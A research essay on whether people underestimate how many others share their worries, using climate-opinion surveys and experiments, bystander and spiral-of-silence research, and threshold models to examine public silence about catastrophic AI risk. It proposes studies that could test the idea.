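| Study and place | View or behaviour | Actual | Guess | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparkman and colleagues, United States | Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% | −23 |
| Sparkman and colleagues, United States | Supports a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies | 67% | 37% | −30 |
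| Sparkman and colleagues, United States | Supports renewable energy projects on public land | 80% | 43% | −37 |
| Sparkman and colleagues, United States | Supports a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% | −28 |
| Andre and colleagues, United States | Tries to fight global warming | 62% | 51% | −11 |
| Andre and colleagues, United States | Thinks people should try to fight it | 79% | 61% | −18 |
| Andre and colleagues, United States | Thinks people should regularly use alternatives to the car | 73% | 45% | −28 |
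| Barnfield and colleagues, Germany | Supports a tax on aviation fuel | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Barnfield and colleagues, Germany | Supports a carbon tax on all goods and services | 41% | 47% | +6 |
| Barnfield and colleagues, Germany | Supports banning new petrol and diesel cars by 2030 | 28% | 33% | +5 |

The strongest evidence of pluralistic ignorance comes from Sparkman and colleagues, who surveyed 6,119 American adults. Between 79% and 88% of them underestimated public support, depending on the question. On average, they put support well below 50% even for a policy that two-thirds of Americans supported, so the error can't be explained by people answering 50% when they were unsure. Democrats, Republicans and independents all put support below half, and residents of every state underestimated it. There was also some false consensus, since Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points lower than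 Democrats', but this difference was small compared with the error that all three groups made. The guesses for the whole country were closest to the actual level of support among Republicans alone.

People guessed no more accurately about their own state than about the country, which is surprising if people learn what others think from those around them. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that local opinion and conservative news both mislead people, but their evidence is correlational and they call it preliminary. They also describe an older idea that beliefs about public opinion can lag decades behind actual opinion, especially when opinion has changed recently and laws have not.

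Mildenberger and Tingley found that the public in both China and the United States underestimated how many people accept statements about climate change, although people who accepted a statement gave higher estimates than those who rejected it. In August 2016 they also surveyed just over a hundred congressional staff, whose job depends on knowing what voters want. Staff underestimated public support for regulating carbon dioxide, whether or not they wanted to regulate it.

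The same researchers asked people on an online marketplace to write down the reasons a believer or a disbeliever in climate change would give. Participants who believed in it and those who didn't wrote much the same things. They seem to have understood fairly well why others disagreed with them, even though people in general badly misjudged how many did.

The mistake looks nearly universal in some surveys. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) draws on a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries, in which 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change but people thought that only 43% were. People guessed too low by 44 points in Guinea, 28 in Germany and 13 in France. Yet the Germans in the table, whom Barnfield and colleagues surveyed at about the same time, were roughly right about their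 compatriots or guessed too high. We therefore can't say that a nation has pluralistic ignorance about climate change in general. Perhaps Germans are realistic about other people's opinions on policy but cynical about whether they would pay.

People also overestimate how many others hold a view or do something. The typical German guess was too high for four of the five statements in the survey, including the two most popular. Americans in Andre and colleagues' survey slightly overestimated how many others used green electricity, and were about right on how many were politically active on climate change. Mildenberger and Tingley cite earlier research in which Americans overestimated public support for a unilateral foreign policy. People in a majority don't necessarily feel outnumbered, so only measurement can show whether people who worry about AI feel that way.

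### What happens when people learn the truth

Barnfield and colleagues give three reasons why learning that a view is popular might matter. People who already hold it may feel freer to say so, and may decide that acting is worth the trouble because enough others will act too. People who don't hold it may take its popularity as evidence for it. For AI risk, these effects would change what people say, what they do and whether they agree, respectively.

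The most encouraging experiment is by Andre and colleagues, who surveyed another 6,000 Americans in April 2021 and again asked them to guess. They then told one randomly chosen group that 62% of Americans tried to fight global warming, told another that 79% thought people should, and told a third nothing. Finally, each person divided $450 between themselves and the climate charity. The group told nothing gave $249 on average. Learning the 62% figure raised the average donation by $12 (about 5%), and learning the 79% figure raised it by $16 (about 6%).

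Both figures also raised support for climate policies slightly, by 0.09 and 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Willingness to protest, volunteer or contact officials didn't change by more than chance could explain. Respondents made all these choices within minutes of seeing the figures, and Andre and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of a single message may fade.

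The 62% figure had its largest effects on sceptics, although the theory of pluralistic ignorance predicts that the truth should encourage people who already care but think they are alone. It raised donations by $39 among people who did not accept that humans cause climate change, and by $24 among those who were not worried about it. Among people who were worried, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Andre and colleagues compared these groups in an exploratory analysis, so the pattern needs to be replicated. If it holds, learning that they were outnumbered moved people more than learning that they had company. Sceptics may have treated the majority as evidence, or wanted to do what others do.

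Mildenberger and Tingley also found an effect, but from a different kind of correction. They told some Americans that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening, which raised support for the climate accord by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Americans who learn that the Chinese public takes the problem seriously have good reason to expect China to keep its promises, which makes the accord a better deal, but they learn nothing about whether their own neighbours agree with them.

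The German experiment was a harder test because Barnfield and colleagues surveyed people again two weeks later. Half of the respondents saw an illustrated page of real poll results, including that 90% of Germans thought human activity contributed to global warming and 84% thought the government was doing too little. Of the 2,801 people in the first survey, 2,019 answered the second.

After two weeks, people who had seen the page still gave higher estimates of public support on four of the five statements, by two to three points. Among those who had started with the lowest guesses about a carbon tax, the rise was about eight points. But the page had no detectable effect on whether people blamed humans for global warming, supported any of the policies, or planned to fly less, take public transport or switch to green energy. Even the people whose guesses had risen most did not change their views.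 Right after seeing the page, people thought parliament was somewhat more likely to pass three of the four climate measures, but this effect had disappeared two weeks later, after a federal election.

This result is evidence against the hope that correcting second-order beliefs will change minds, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The page raised people's estimates of what others believe by only two or three points, which could hardly have changed their own beliefs much. Most Germans in the study also had no underestimate to correct. On the carbon tax, the typical guess was already six points above the level of agreement in the survey, and the page pushed guesses higher. In a country where most people underestimated a majority by 30 points, the same page might do more. Powdthavee and Geiger report that the evidence on such corrections is mixed, and that corrections tend to work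 best where the mistake is large.

In *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies* (May 2026), Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite recruited 1,587 American Democrats and Republicans online and asked them how many registered voters supported a carbon tax. They then told half of the participants the real figure. All participants decided how to split $10 between themselves and a group that lobbies for climate policies, and then named the smallest payment they would accept to join a video discussion about climate policy with someone from their own party.

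Learning the figure made people's guesses more accurate but didn't raise donations. Among people who had underestimated support, those who learned the figure gave about as much as those who didn't. Among people who had overestimated it, those who learned the figure gave less. Galdikiene and colleagues suggest that people dislike paying for a common cause when others hold back, and that they find it easier to keep money than to give more of it away. Andre and colleagues found no such drop in donations among people who had guessed too high, but their participants had a larger sum to divide and a charity that offsets emissions rather than one that lobbies for a tax. The experiments differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

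People who had learned the real level of support asked for less money to attend the discussion, though they gave no more in private than people who hadn't learned it and said they supported climate policies no more strongly. This combination is the best sign in these studies that the truth can free people to speak. But it is a single result, and the participants knew they would be talking to a member of their own party.

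Hearing that few people share a concern may influence people more than hearing that many do. Barnfield and colleagues describe an earlier American experiment in which researchers falsely told some participants that only a small minority believed in human-caused climate change and would consider changing their habits. Those participants became less willing to act, but telling others that this group was a majority often had no effect. If people respond similarly to AI risk, a headline about public indifference could discourage more people than a headline about public concern would encourage.

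### Whether a worried majority is unaware of itself

A version of this argument for AI would be that most people accept the catastrophic AI risk claim, but most of those who accept it think they are in a minority, so they say and do little about it. If they learned that they were in the majority, the argument goes, they would say and do more. This is plausible, but each step needs its own evidence, and the climate studies can supply only some of it.

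Whether most people accept the claim depends on what counts as accepting it. Most people agree, when asked, that AI could threaten humanity, but far fewer call extinction likely, and there is no evidence that most people worry about it day to day. If Ruth thinks that few people at work lie awake over AI, she is probably right, and telling her so is unlikely to embolden her. Correcting people's beliefs honestly would mean telling them that most people agree there is a risk, without implying that most people worry about it day to day.

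The second step is the most important, and nobody seems to have tested it. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have asked people how many others they think accept that AI could cause human extinction and compared their guesses with the actual number. The closest poll result is that most voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. This suggests they don't think everyone else is indifferent, but a forecast about politics doesn't show what they think others believe about extinction.

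There are reasons to expect people to underestimate public concern about catastrophic AI risk. Few people name AI when pollsters ask an open-ended question about the causes of extinction, so Ruth has probably heard few of her neighbours bring it up. Public opinion may also have changed faster than people's impressions of it, and governments have passed few laws that would have alerted her to the change. If the true figure is 60% or 70%, people who don't know and guess 50% would also lower the average estimate.

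But one likely cause of Americans' mistake about climate change may be weaker for AI. Americans' guesses about support for climate policy resembled the views of Republicans, perhaps because people see the subject as a fight between the parties and give the opponents too much weight. In the August 2023 poll about AI as a threat to the human race, Democrats and Republicans agreed at about the same rate. If people don't see AI risk as a partisan issue, they have no well-known group of opponents to overcount. Newspapers have also printed many polls about fear of AI in the autumn of 2026, so some people may now correctly estimate, or even overestimate, how common that fear is.

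The people who care most about AI risk may be the most likely to overestimate how many others share their concern. Those who use forums about AI risk meet far more believers there than they would among the general public. If the carbon-tax result carries over to AI, learning the true figure could disappoint them and reduce their donations without affecting less involved people. No experiment has tested this for AI.

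Even if people underestimate how many others share their views, that may not be why they keep quiet. Ruth might say nothing because the subject never comes up, because she doesn't know what anyone could do, or because hospital waiting lists bother her more. In Andre and colleagues' first survey, people who thought 10 percentage points more Americans believed in fighting global warming gave only about $6.50 more of the $450, after allowing for differences in their values and background. Second-order beliefs mattered, but altruism predicted giving far better. There is no obvious reason why second-order beliefs should be the main factor with AI, where many people haven't decided what they think.

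Learning what others actually think would not necessarily lead people to act, either. The experiments on climate change offer some evidence that it makes people more willing to talk about the issue, mixed evidence that it makes them give money, and almost none that it makes them campaign. All of this evidence concerns climate change, which people have argued about for decades. Opinions about AI may be less settled and so easier to move, in either direction.

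### A study that would test it

Most of the tools for a proper test already exist. Researchers would first ask a random sample of adults whether they think extinction from AI is possible, whether they think it is likely this century, how often they worry about it, and whether they would raise it with a friend. Separate questions are needed because these are different kinds of acceptance. Respondents would then guess how many out of 100 people gave each answer, and win a small prize for coming close. If the argument is right, the people who agree that AI could cause extinction should think that fewer than half of others do. A low average guess across the whole sample wouldn't be enough, because the people who disagree could produce that result by themselves.

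To allow for shrugging, the researchers could add a question that nobody would be shy about answering, such as whether people prefer a window seat. The level of agreement on that question should be about the same as on AI. If people underestimate the preference for window seats by ten points and agreement about AI by twelve, only two points are left for pluralistic ignorance to explain. The researchers could also recruit whole workplaces as well as strangers. Ruth's silence at lunch presumably depends on what she thinks her colleagues believe, and only a survey of her office could show whether she is wrong.

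The second part would be an experiment in which one group learns the true share of people who agree about AI and another learns a true but irrelevant figure. Barnfield and colleagues recommend caution about studies, like their own, in which the comparison group sees nothing, since being shown anything can affect people's answers. Both groups would then say how likely they think extinction is, rank AI among other problems, decide whether to give money to a group working on it, and say how much they would need to be paid to discuss it with a stranger. The researchers would ask again two weeks later and, ideally, after several months.

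The results would show how mistaken beliefs about public opinion affect people. If those who already agreed became more willing to talk but no more convinced, their silence had come at least partly from a mistake about what others think. If sceptics became more convinced instead, they had treated the majority view as evidence, and worried people had not been staying silent because they thought few others agreed. If only people's guesses about public opinion improved, as happened in Germany, their mistake was real but had little effect on anything else.

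Such a study would need around 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, about the size that Andre and colleagues found for policy support. The argument applies only to people who agree with the claim and underestimate how many others do. If they made up 45% of the population, each group would need more than 5,400 people to include enough of them.

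## Embarrassment, silence and sudden changes in what people say

Someone can worry about AI, know that others worry too, and still say nothing. Suppose Ruth, who works at a plumbing firm, expects her colleagues to roll their eyes if she mentions extinction at lunch. That injunctive norm can silence her without changing her mind. She would look foolish only for a moment, but one remark there won't make anybody safer, so she has little reason to speak. Her colleagues see only that she is calm. If three of them share her worry and keep quiet for the same reason, all four will go on expecting disapproval that none of them feels.

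No one seems to have measured how often this happens with AI. The evidence comes from staged emergencies and surveys about politics, and the writers who apply it to AI argue mostly by analogy.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley gave students a questionnaire and let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In another version, all three people in the room were real participants. Somebody reported the smoke in three of these eight groups, whereas about 98% of groups would have reported it if each person had behaved as students did alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that the other five groups did nothing even when the smoke made them cough. According to a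 textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the smoke eventually filled the room.

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, quotes interviews in which students who had not reported the smoke said they had ruled out a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. These accounts don't support the conclusion that the students were alarmed but too embarrassed to show it.

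They may also have been saving face in the interview. But if they were telling the truth, the others' calm had changed what they believed about the smoke, which is informational influence. Students who were alone also noticed the smoke sooner, within about five seconds, while the first person in a group to notice it took about twenty, perhaps because people avoid looking around when they might seem to stare. So the experiment is good evidence that being among calm people suppresses reactions to danger, but weaker evidence that embarrassment silences people who are already worried.

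A second experiment from the same year makes embarrassment look even less important. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had participants overhear an epileptic seizure. Some believed that nobody else could hear it, and others believed that one or four other people could. Participants were slower to report the seizure when they thought others were listening, even though those others couldn't see what they did. Darley and Latané suggested that each person felt less responsible. Grace finds it unsatisfying to need two theories for two such similar results, but with AI both could easily apply to the same person. Ruth may keep quiet both because she would look silly and because she assumes that somebody at a university is dealing with it.

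Later research confirms that bystanders inhibit one another. *The Bystander-Effect* combines 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and finds that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average, a modest effect, and by less in dangerous situations. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%.

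The large man was more dangerous, but he also made it clearer that the woman was in trouble, so the experiment can't show whether bystanders respond to how severe a danger is or how clear it is. Human extinction would be worse than any assault, but the signs of it are about as ambiguous as smoke that might be steam. If bystanders act because a danger is clear rather than because it is severe, the exception won't help warnings about AI.

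### The spiral of silence

People in the smoke-filled room may never have come to believe they were in danger, whereas the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann was interested in people who know what they think and hide it. Her theory of the spiral of silence, from the 1970s, holds that people constantly sense which opinions are gaining or losing ground. Because they fear isolation, those who feel outnumbered say less. Their opinion then seems even rarer, and more of the people who hold it go quiet. A list of the theory's main components, quoted in Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Spiral of Silence*, includes an issue that interests and divides the public. AI risk plausibly meets both conditions.

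People speak slightly more freely about politics when they think others agree with them. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies of this effect and found an average correlation of about 0.1. If half of a population feels supported and half feels outnumbered, and half of everyone speaks up, a correlation of 0.1 means that 55% of those who feel supported speak, compared with 45% of those who feel outnumbered. Whether someone talks about politics must depend mostly on other things, such as how much the subject interests them.

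A correlation measured once also can't show a spiral, because the theory is about change over time. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, notes that few studies have tested that part of it. He surveyed people three times about unemployment and found that as their sense of the opinion climate changed, so did their willingness to speak, which supports the theory. A small effect could therefore grow if each round of silence leads to more silence, but how far it would grow for AI is unknown. Judging by the evidence about politics, convincing Ruth's whole office that worry about AI is common would probably get only a few more people to mention it, at least at first.

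### Whether people are waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote his essay to argue against a common view among AI researchers in 2017. They thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can, was too far off for anyone to do useful safety research yet. He begins his reply by explaining what a fire alarm does.

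He argues that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. Yet people leave when they hear an alarm and stay put when they see smoke. He concludes that people leave because the alarm creates common knowledge, not because of the evidence it provides. Everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving.

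He adds that people misread their own hesitation. They think they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are unsure what the others would think of them. He suggests a test for anyone who feels too uncertain about AGI to act. They imagine believing that there is a 50% chance of AGI by some date, and that everyone else on Earth believes the same and agrees on the right way to respond. If responding would then feel easier, their hesitation did not come from uncertainty about the date.

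People who say it is too early to work on AGI safety are in effect waiting for a sign that the time has come. Yudkowsky argues that no such sign will arrive. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he oversaw one three years later. Both men were leaders in their fields. Progress depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else can expect even less warning.

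Yudkowsky also distrusts researchers who say AGI is distant because their work is so hard. He argues that frontier research is always hard for the people doing it, and that better tools make the same task easy within a few years. He also doubts that their forecasts rest on a detailed picture of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were sure nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. One of them named a score of 80% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, a paper reported a score of about 70%, up from a previous best of 50% to 60% but still below 80%.

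He also cites a survey of 352 researchers. One group gave an even chance that machines could fully automate all occupations within 121 years. Another group gave the same odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Yudkowsky takes the gap as a sign that respondents were saying what sounded respectable. Commenters on the essay suggested instead that the first group, having already given dates for several particular jobs, may have felt obliged to give a later date for "all occupations" than for any of those jobs.

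The last part of the argument is about milestones. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. Sceptics can say the same about any task that AI masters. And the signs that leading researchers say would persuade them, such as knowing how to build AGI themselves, will appear only when AGI is almost finished. Yudkowsky concludes that people who wait until acting no longer feels embarrassing will be too late to help.

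The essay is about when AGI will arrive and the people who might work on its safety. Applying it to the public's views on catastrophe requires a further inference, because someone can think AGI is imminent and expect it to be wonderful. Yudkowsky also chose his historical cases because they surprised experts, although he acknowledges that predictions of "fifty years" have often been right.

Grace accepts that people are less likely to act on a risk when others are watching, but she doubts that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant who had company stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant. According to later accounts, some diners had wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and alarms, though Grace isn't sure how well supported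 that explanation is.

When fire alarms do get people out, Grace thinks it is partly because they wake people who are asleep, the noise is unbearable, and in a university hall the authorities will be angry with anyone who stays. Alarms also give people a reason to act that doesn't depend on their own judgment, so someone who gets up to look for a fire because an alarm is ringing seems more sensible than someone who does so because he thinks he smells smoke. Evidence about AI can work in the same way without convincing everyone at once. Grace's examples in 2021 included what the language model GPT-3 could do and a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

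In her view, people usually escape danger by talking. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another sniffs and says yes, and a third goes to look. At each step people show slightly more or less concern, until the group settles on leaving or staying. She thinks society responded to the thinning ozone layer in much this way, beginning with a few worried scientists. So the lack of an alarm is no reason for people to act on a danger before they find it convincing. She would rather they ask themselves how far embarrassment has lowered their concern, correct for it, and react kindly when others raise odd-sounding worries.

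Grace also questions whether fear is what embarrasses people. She would find it just as hard to wear a cape in public, correct a professor's equation in front of a class, or tell a group on its way to a Japanese restaurant that an Italian one would suit everybody better, and none of these would make her look frightened. Perhaps getting up to leave implicitly asks others to follow, and the painful part is when nobody does. A person who says "I'm just going outside because I'm unreasonably cautious" admits to being fearful but asks nothing of anyone else. That remark should make leaving harder if the shame is about fear, but easier if it is about asking others to follow and failing. Grace suspects it would make leaving easier. Ruth could try the same with AI by saying that she worries about all sorts of things.

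Events since then partly support both of them. Yudkowsky predicted that sceptics would keep pointing out that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. Chatbots now can, and experts still disagree about how much danger there is, so reaching that milestone didn't work as an alarm. But hundreds of researchers and executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction without an alarm. Public discussion moved, as Grace expected, though it may not move fast enough. In the smoke-filled room experiment, three of the eight groups reported the smoke, but the other five still hadn't when the experiment ended. In a footnote, Grace says she suspects people will coordinate too late on AI, which puts her closer to Yudkowsky than the rest of her essay suggests.

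### Speaking without shame

If people learn from one another's manner whether a worry is acceptable, then those who speak have some influence over the norm. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that many of them use that influence badly. He writes that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so when a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, they learn that the belief is shameful and dismiss it. In his view, they are more likely to take it seriously when the speaker treats it as a plain and serious problem that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies have also raised.

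Soares's second complaint is that people who fear extinction often talk about milder dangers because they expect these to be better received. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them said that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, in a process that could start within three years.

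His other example is SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed. Soares had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. He sums up the final version as requiring annual safety reports. He thinks this made politicians suspicious, because people who expect everyone to die wouldn't normally ask for reports. A friend who helped draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and should have been milder. Soares concedes that he and his friend could each interpret the veto as support for what they already believed.

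In the comments on the forum version of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed. But he thought it was usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots or is badly mistaken about how many people agree. It also becomes harder for them to say that they don't find the point obvious and ask for the reasons. Shlegeris prefers to state his concerns plainly while signalling which parts he expects people to find hard to accept. He thinks it is easier to persuade someone that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take what humans have.

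Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to condescend or feign certainty. He worried that people who argue among themselves about whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or 90% then sound hesitant in front of outsiders. He thought both camps could honestly say that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and that this is reckless. He also thought that people working on policy too often presented themselves as defending a fringe view when they weren't. Shlegeris doubted that arguments over percentages much affected how people spoke to officials. Another commenter, whose own estimate was nearer 25%, said he couldn't honestly tell people that AI development should simply stop, because some ways of stopping it might make matters worse.

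After this exchange, the two men agree about most of what a good speaker would do, but they still disagree about what has made politicians more receptive. Shlegeris attributes the change almost entirely to improvements in AI. Soares says officials were already surprisingly receptive in the summer of 2023, and that blunt speakers have helped move opinion since.

The case for courage rests mostly on anecdote. Its firmest numbers come from requests to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. Soares acknowledges that the rest of the evidence is selective. Few famous people replied to emails sent without an introduction, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Nobody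 sent out an apologetic version of the book for comparison, so the praise could be a response to its arguments, its authors or the progress of AI rather than its unapologetic tone.

The dinner doesn't let us separate the effects of manner and content either. Shlegeris points out that it is evidence about which beliefs the official shared, but little evidence about how to voice them. An experimenter could have one actor deliver the same short warning steadily to some groups and with nervous laughter to others, then ask listeners how likely they think catastrophe is and whether they would be embarrassed to repeat the warning to a friend. Soares's theory predicts a difference on both questions. Testing whether a speaker should open with extinction at all would require different scripts.

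### Private views and public statements

Soares reports that some members of Congress praised the book in private but that none of them would endorse it publicly. This suggests what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which is stating in public a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. A senator who fears AI falsifies his view if he tells a reporter that such fears are overblown, but only hides it if he declines to comment.

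According to Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), a person choosing what to say weighs what society ends up doing, how others will treat her for what she says, and the satisfaction of being honest. One person's statement rarely changes what society does, so in practice she mostly weighs her reputation against her honesty. Two people with identical fears about AI may therefore say opposite things because one minds lying more or has less to lose.

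This is hard to apply to the members of Congress because a private conversation has an audience too. Some people have told Soares that officials were probably saying what they thought their supporters wanted to hear. If so, their private praise was insincere. Falsification can also make worry look more common than it is. Someone whose friends and employer all expect catastrophe may profess more fear than she feels. Anonymous surveys are a better guide to private views than private conversations or speeches, but they don't show what people will say under their own names.

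### A hundred people with different thresholds

Even a perfect survey of private opinion could fail to predict what people say publicly. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in 1978 with a model of a crowd that might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before they join in. The model applies equally well to speaking publicly.

Imagine a company with 100 employees, all of whom privately think that AI could end in catastrophe. Each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must say so before they will. One employee has a threshold of 0, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The employee with threshold 0 speaks first, which leads the employee with threshold 1 to speak. Those two are enough for the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

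Now suppose that the employee with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, and nothing else changes. The first employee still speaks, but nobody has a threshold of 1 any more. The two people with a threshold of 2 are waiting for a second speaker, so the first employee is the only person in the company who says anything.

Let N(k) be the number of people whose threshold is k or lower. If k people are speaking, N(k) people will be speaking next, and the talk stops spreading at the first k for which N(k) equals k. In the first company, N(0) is 1, N(1) is 2, and so on, until 100 people are speaking. In the second, N(1) is still 1, so the talk stops spreading with one person speaking.

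A visitor would conclude that everyone at the first company was worried and that the second had one eccentric employee. An anonymous poll would find that everyone at both companies was worried. Even a survey that measured thresholds would hide the difference if it reported only the average, which is 49.5 at the first company and 49.51 at the second. Everyone may stay silent even when the average is low. If all 100 employees had a threshold of 1, nobody would speak, because each would be waiting for one other person to speak first.

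The neat sequence of thresholds makes the example look contrived. Suppose instead that each of the 100 employees gets a random threshold from 0 to 99, with every number equally likely. The chance that nobody gets a 0 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, and in those companies nobody speaks. Fewer than five people speak in about two-thirds of companies, while all 100 speak in just under 3%. These companies have the same private opinions and draw their thresholds in the same way, but chance makes some silent and a few unanimous.

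In practice, how many people someone needs to hear from before speaking up can depend on who those people are. Ruth might need to hear from five colleagues, or only from her manager. She also sees only her own office. This could help talk spread, as Grace suggests when she imagines splitting an auditorium of people who hear an alarm into a hundred rooms of five. Some of the rooms would empty, and people elsewhere might see them go. But it could also stop talk from spreading if the only outspoken person works on another floor.

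In this model, an alarm of the kind Yudkowsky describes would lower everyone's threshold to zero at once, so gaps between thresholds wouldn't matter. The gradual escalation that Grace describes instead needs someone to be ready for each next step. It can therefore succeed in one group and stall in another that is just as worried, which may partly explain why three groups reported the smoke and five didn't.

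### When talk changes what people believe

In Granovetter's example, people only reveal what they already thought. In 1999, Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a process they called an availability cascade, in which talk also creates belief. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples of it come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily it comes to mind and the likelier it seems, so they talk about it more. Some people join in because they take what others say as evidence, and others because they want approval or fear seeming callous. Campaigners who understand the process can set it off deliberately.

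One of their cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a chemical waste dump. They thought public fear there in the late 1970s was far greater than the evidence of harm justified. A true warning can start a cascade as easily as a false one, and a cascade can also spread reassurance. If most of what people hear about AI catastrophe is jokes about killer robots, they will think of those jokes when the subject comes up.

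A sudden increase in public warnings, such as the one in September 2026, could therefore have several causes. People may be voicing worries they already had, picking up new ones from each other, or professing worries they don't have because their peers now expect it. Repeated anonymous surveys would help distinguish these causes. If people talk more while private opinion stays the same, they are either revealing old worries or faking new ones, and the share of people who are privately worried helps show which is more likely. If private worry rises too, the talk may be changing minds, but so could the events people are talking about.

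The Ipsos polls are a rough version of this test. Their results barely changed between August 2025 and October 2026, which is evidence against a large rise in the number of people who believed in the danger. But the polls don't show whether ordinary people, as opposed to executives and politicians, were talking about it more than before.

### Why cascades are easier to explain than to predict

Since nobody recorded people's thresholds beforehand, an analyst can always find a set that fits the outcome. If everybody spoke, the analyst can infer that somebody was ready to speak at each step, and if only one person did, that nobody was ready to speak next. Kuran acknowledged this problem when he applied his theory to the collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. So many people had hidden their opposition that the speed of the collapse surprised both governments and dissidents,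 though afterwards it seemed inevitable. He argued that hidden opposition would lead to such surprises again.

Asking people for their thresholds in advance might not help much. Students in the smoke-filled room denied that the others had influenced them, although the others had plainly made a large difference. Ruth may sincerely say that she would speak up if two colleagues did, and then find that she doesn't. In the example of the 100 employees, one person's answer being off by one would be enough to make the forecast badly wrong.

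The theory does make a prediction about many groups at once, which could be tested on AI. Researchers could recruit a few hundred workplaces, survey everyone's private views, and pick half at random. In those, one employee would agree to bring up the danger at a meeting, and the researchers would count how many others mentioned it over the following month. If thresholds matter, workplaces with equally worried employees should react very differently, with little or no further talk in most and a great deal in a few. If instead one or two more people spoke up in each workplace, roughly in line with how worried its employees were, private opinion would predict public speech better than Granovetter's example suggests.

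## Self-identity and whether people like me worry about this

Suppose Ruth learned that half her colleagues worry about AI and that none of them would roll their eyes if she mentioned it. She might still dismiss the idea of extinction, because she thinks of herself as level-headed and pictures the people who fear it as excitable young men who work in software. Her self-identity would then keep her from taking the risk seriously, even without any pressure from her colleagues' beliefs or disapproval.

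Psychologists have studied self-identity for more than thirty years, mostly by asking people about recycling, food and giving blood. It is easy to confuse with belonging to a group, such as a political party, and with judging evidence to keep one's standing in that group. Pollsters have often compared worry about AI between parties, sexes and age groups, but have hardly ever asked respondents what kind of person they think they are.

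### What self-identity adds to a prediction

In 1991, the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out the theory of planned behaviour. It predicts what people intend to do from whether they expect good results, whether the people who matter to them would approve, and whether they think they can do it. A later version also counts what those people do themselves, so it includes descriptive as well as injunctive norms.

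Paul Sparks and Richard Shepherd expected self-identity to add nothing to these predictions once they had measured attitudes properly. In a study of organic vegetables published in 1992, they asked people how far they thought of themselves as "green consumers". *The operationalization of self-identity in reasoned action models* (Snippe, Peters and Kok, 2021) reports that self-identity did explain another 4% of the variance in people's intentions. Sparks and Shepherd remained sceptical and suspected that the effect would disappear if the measure of attitudes included moral feelings.

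Later estimates vary. A review of six studies put the average addition at 1%. In 2010, Rise, Sheeran and Hukkelberg pooled many more studies and found that self-identity added 6% after accounting for attitudes, norms and perceived control, and 9% when they also accounted for past behaviour. Using the same data, Ajzen and Martin Fishbein calculated a 12-point rise, from 34% to 46%. The size of the effect depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Even 6% is a useful addition to 34%, but it wouldn't help much in predicting what any one person will do.

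Fishbein and Ajzen nevertheless left self-identity out of their theory, because they thought the survey questions about it measured other things. Someone who says "I think of myself as a healthy eater" may only mean that she already eats vegetables or considers health important. Snippe and colleagues partly agree. They collected 342 measures of self-identity from 153 articles and removed duplicates, ambiguous questions and questions that also measured attitudes or norms, which left seven usable types.

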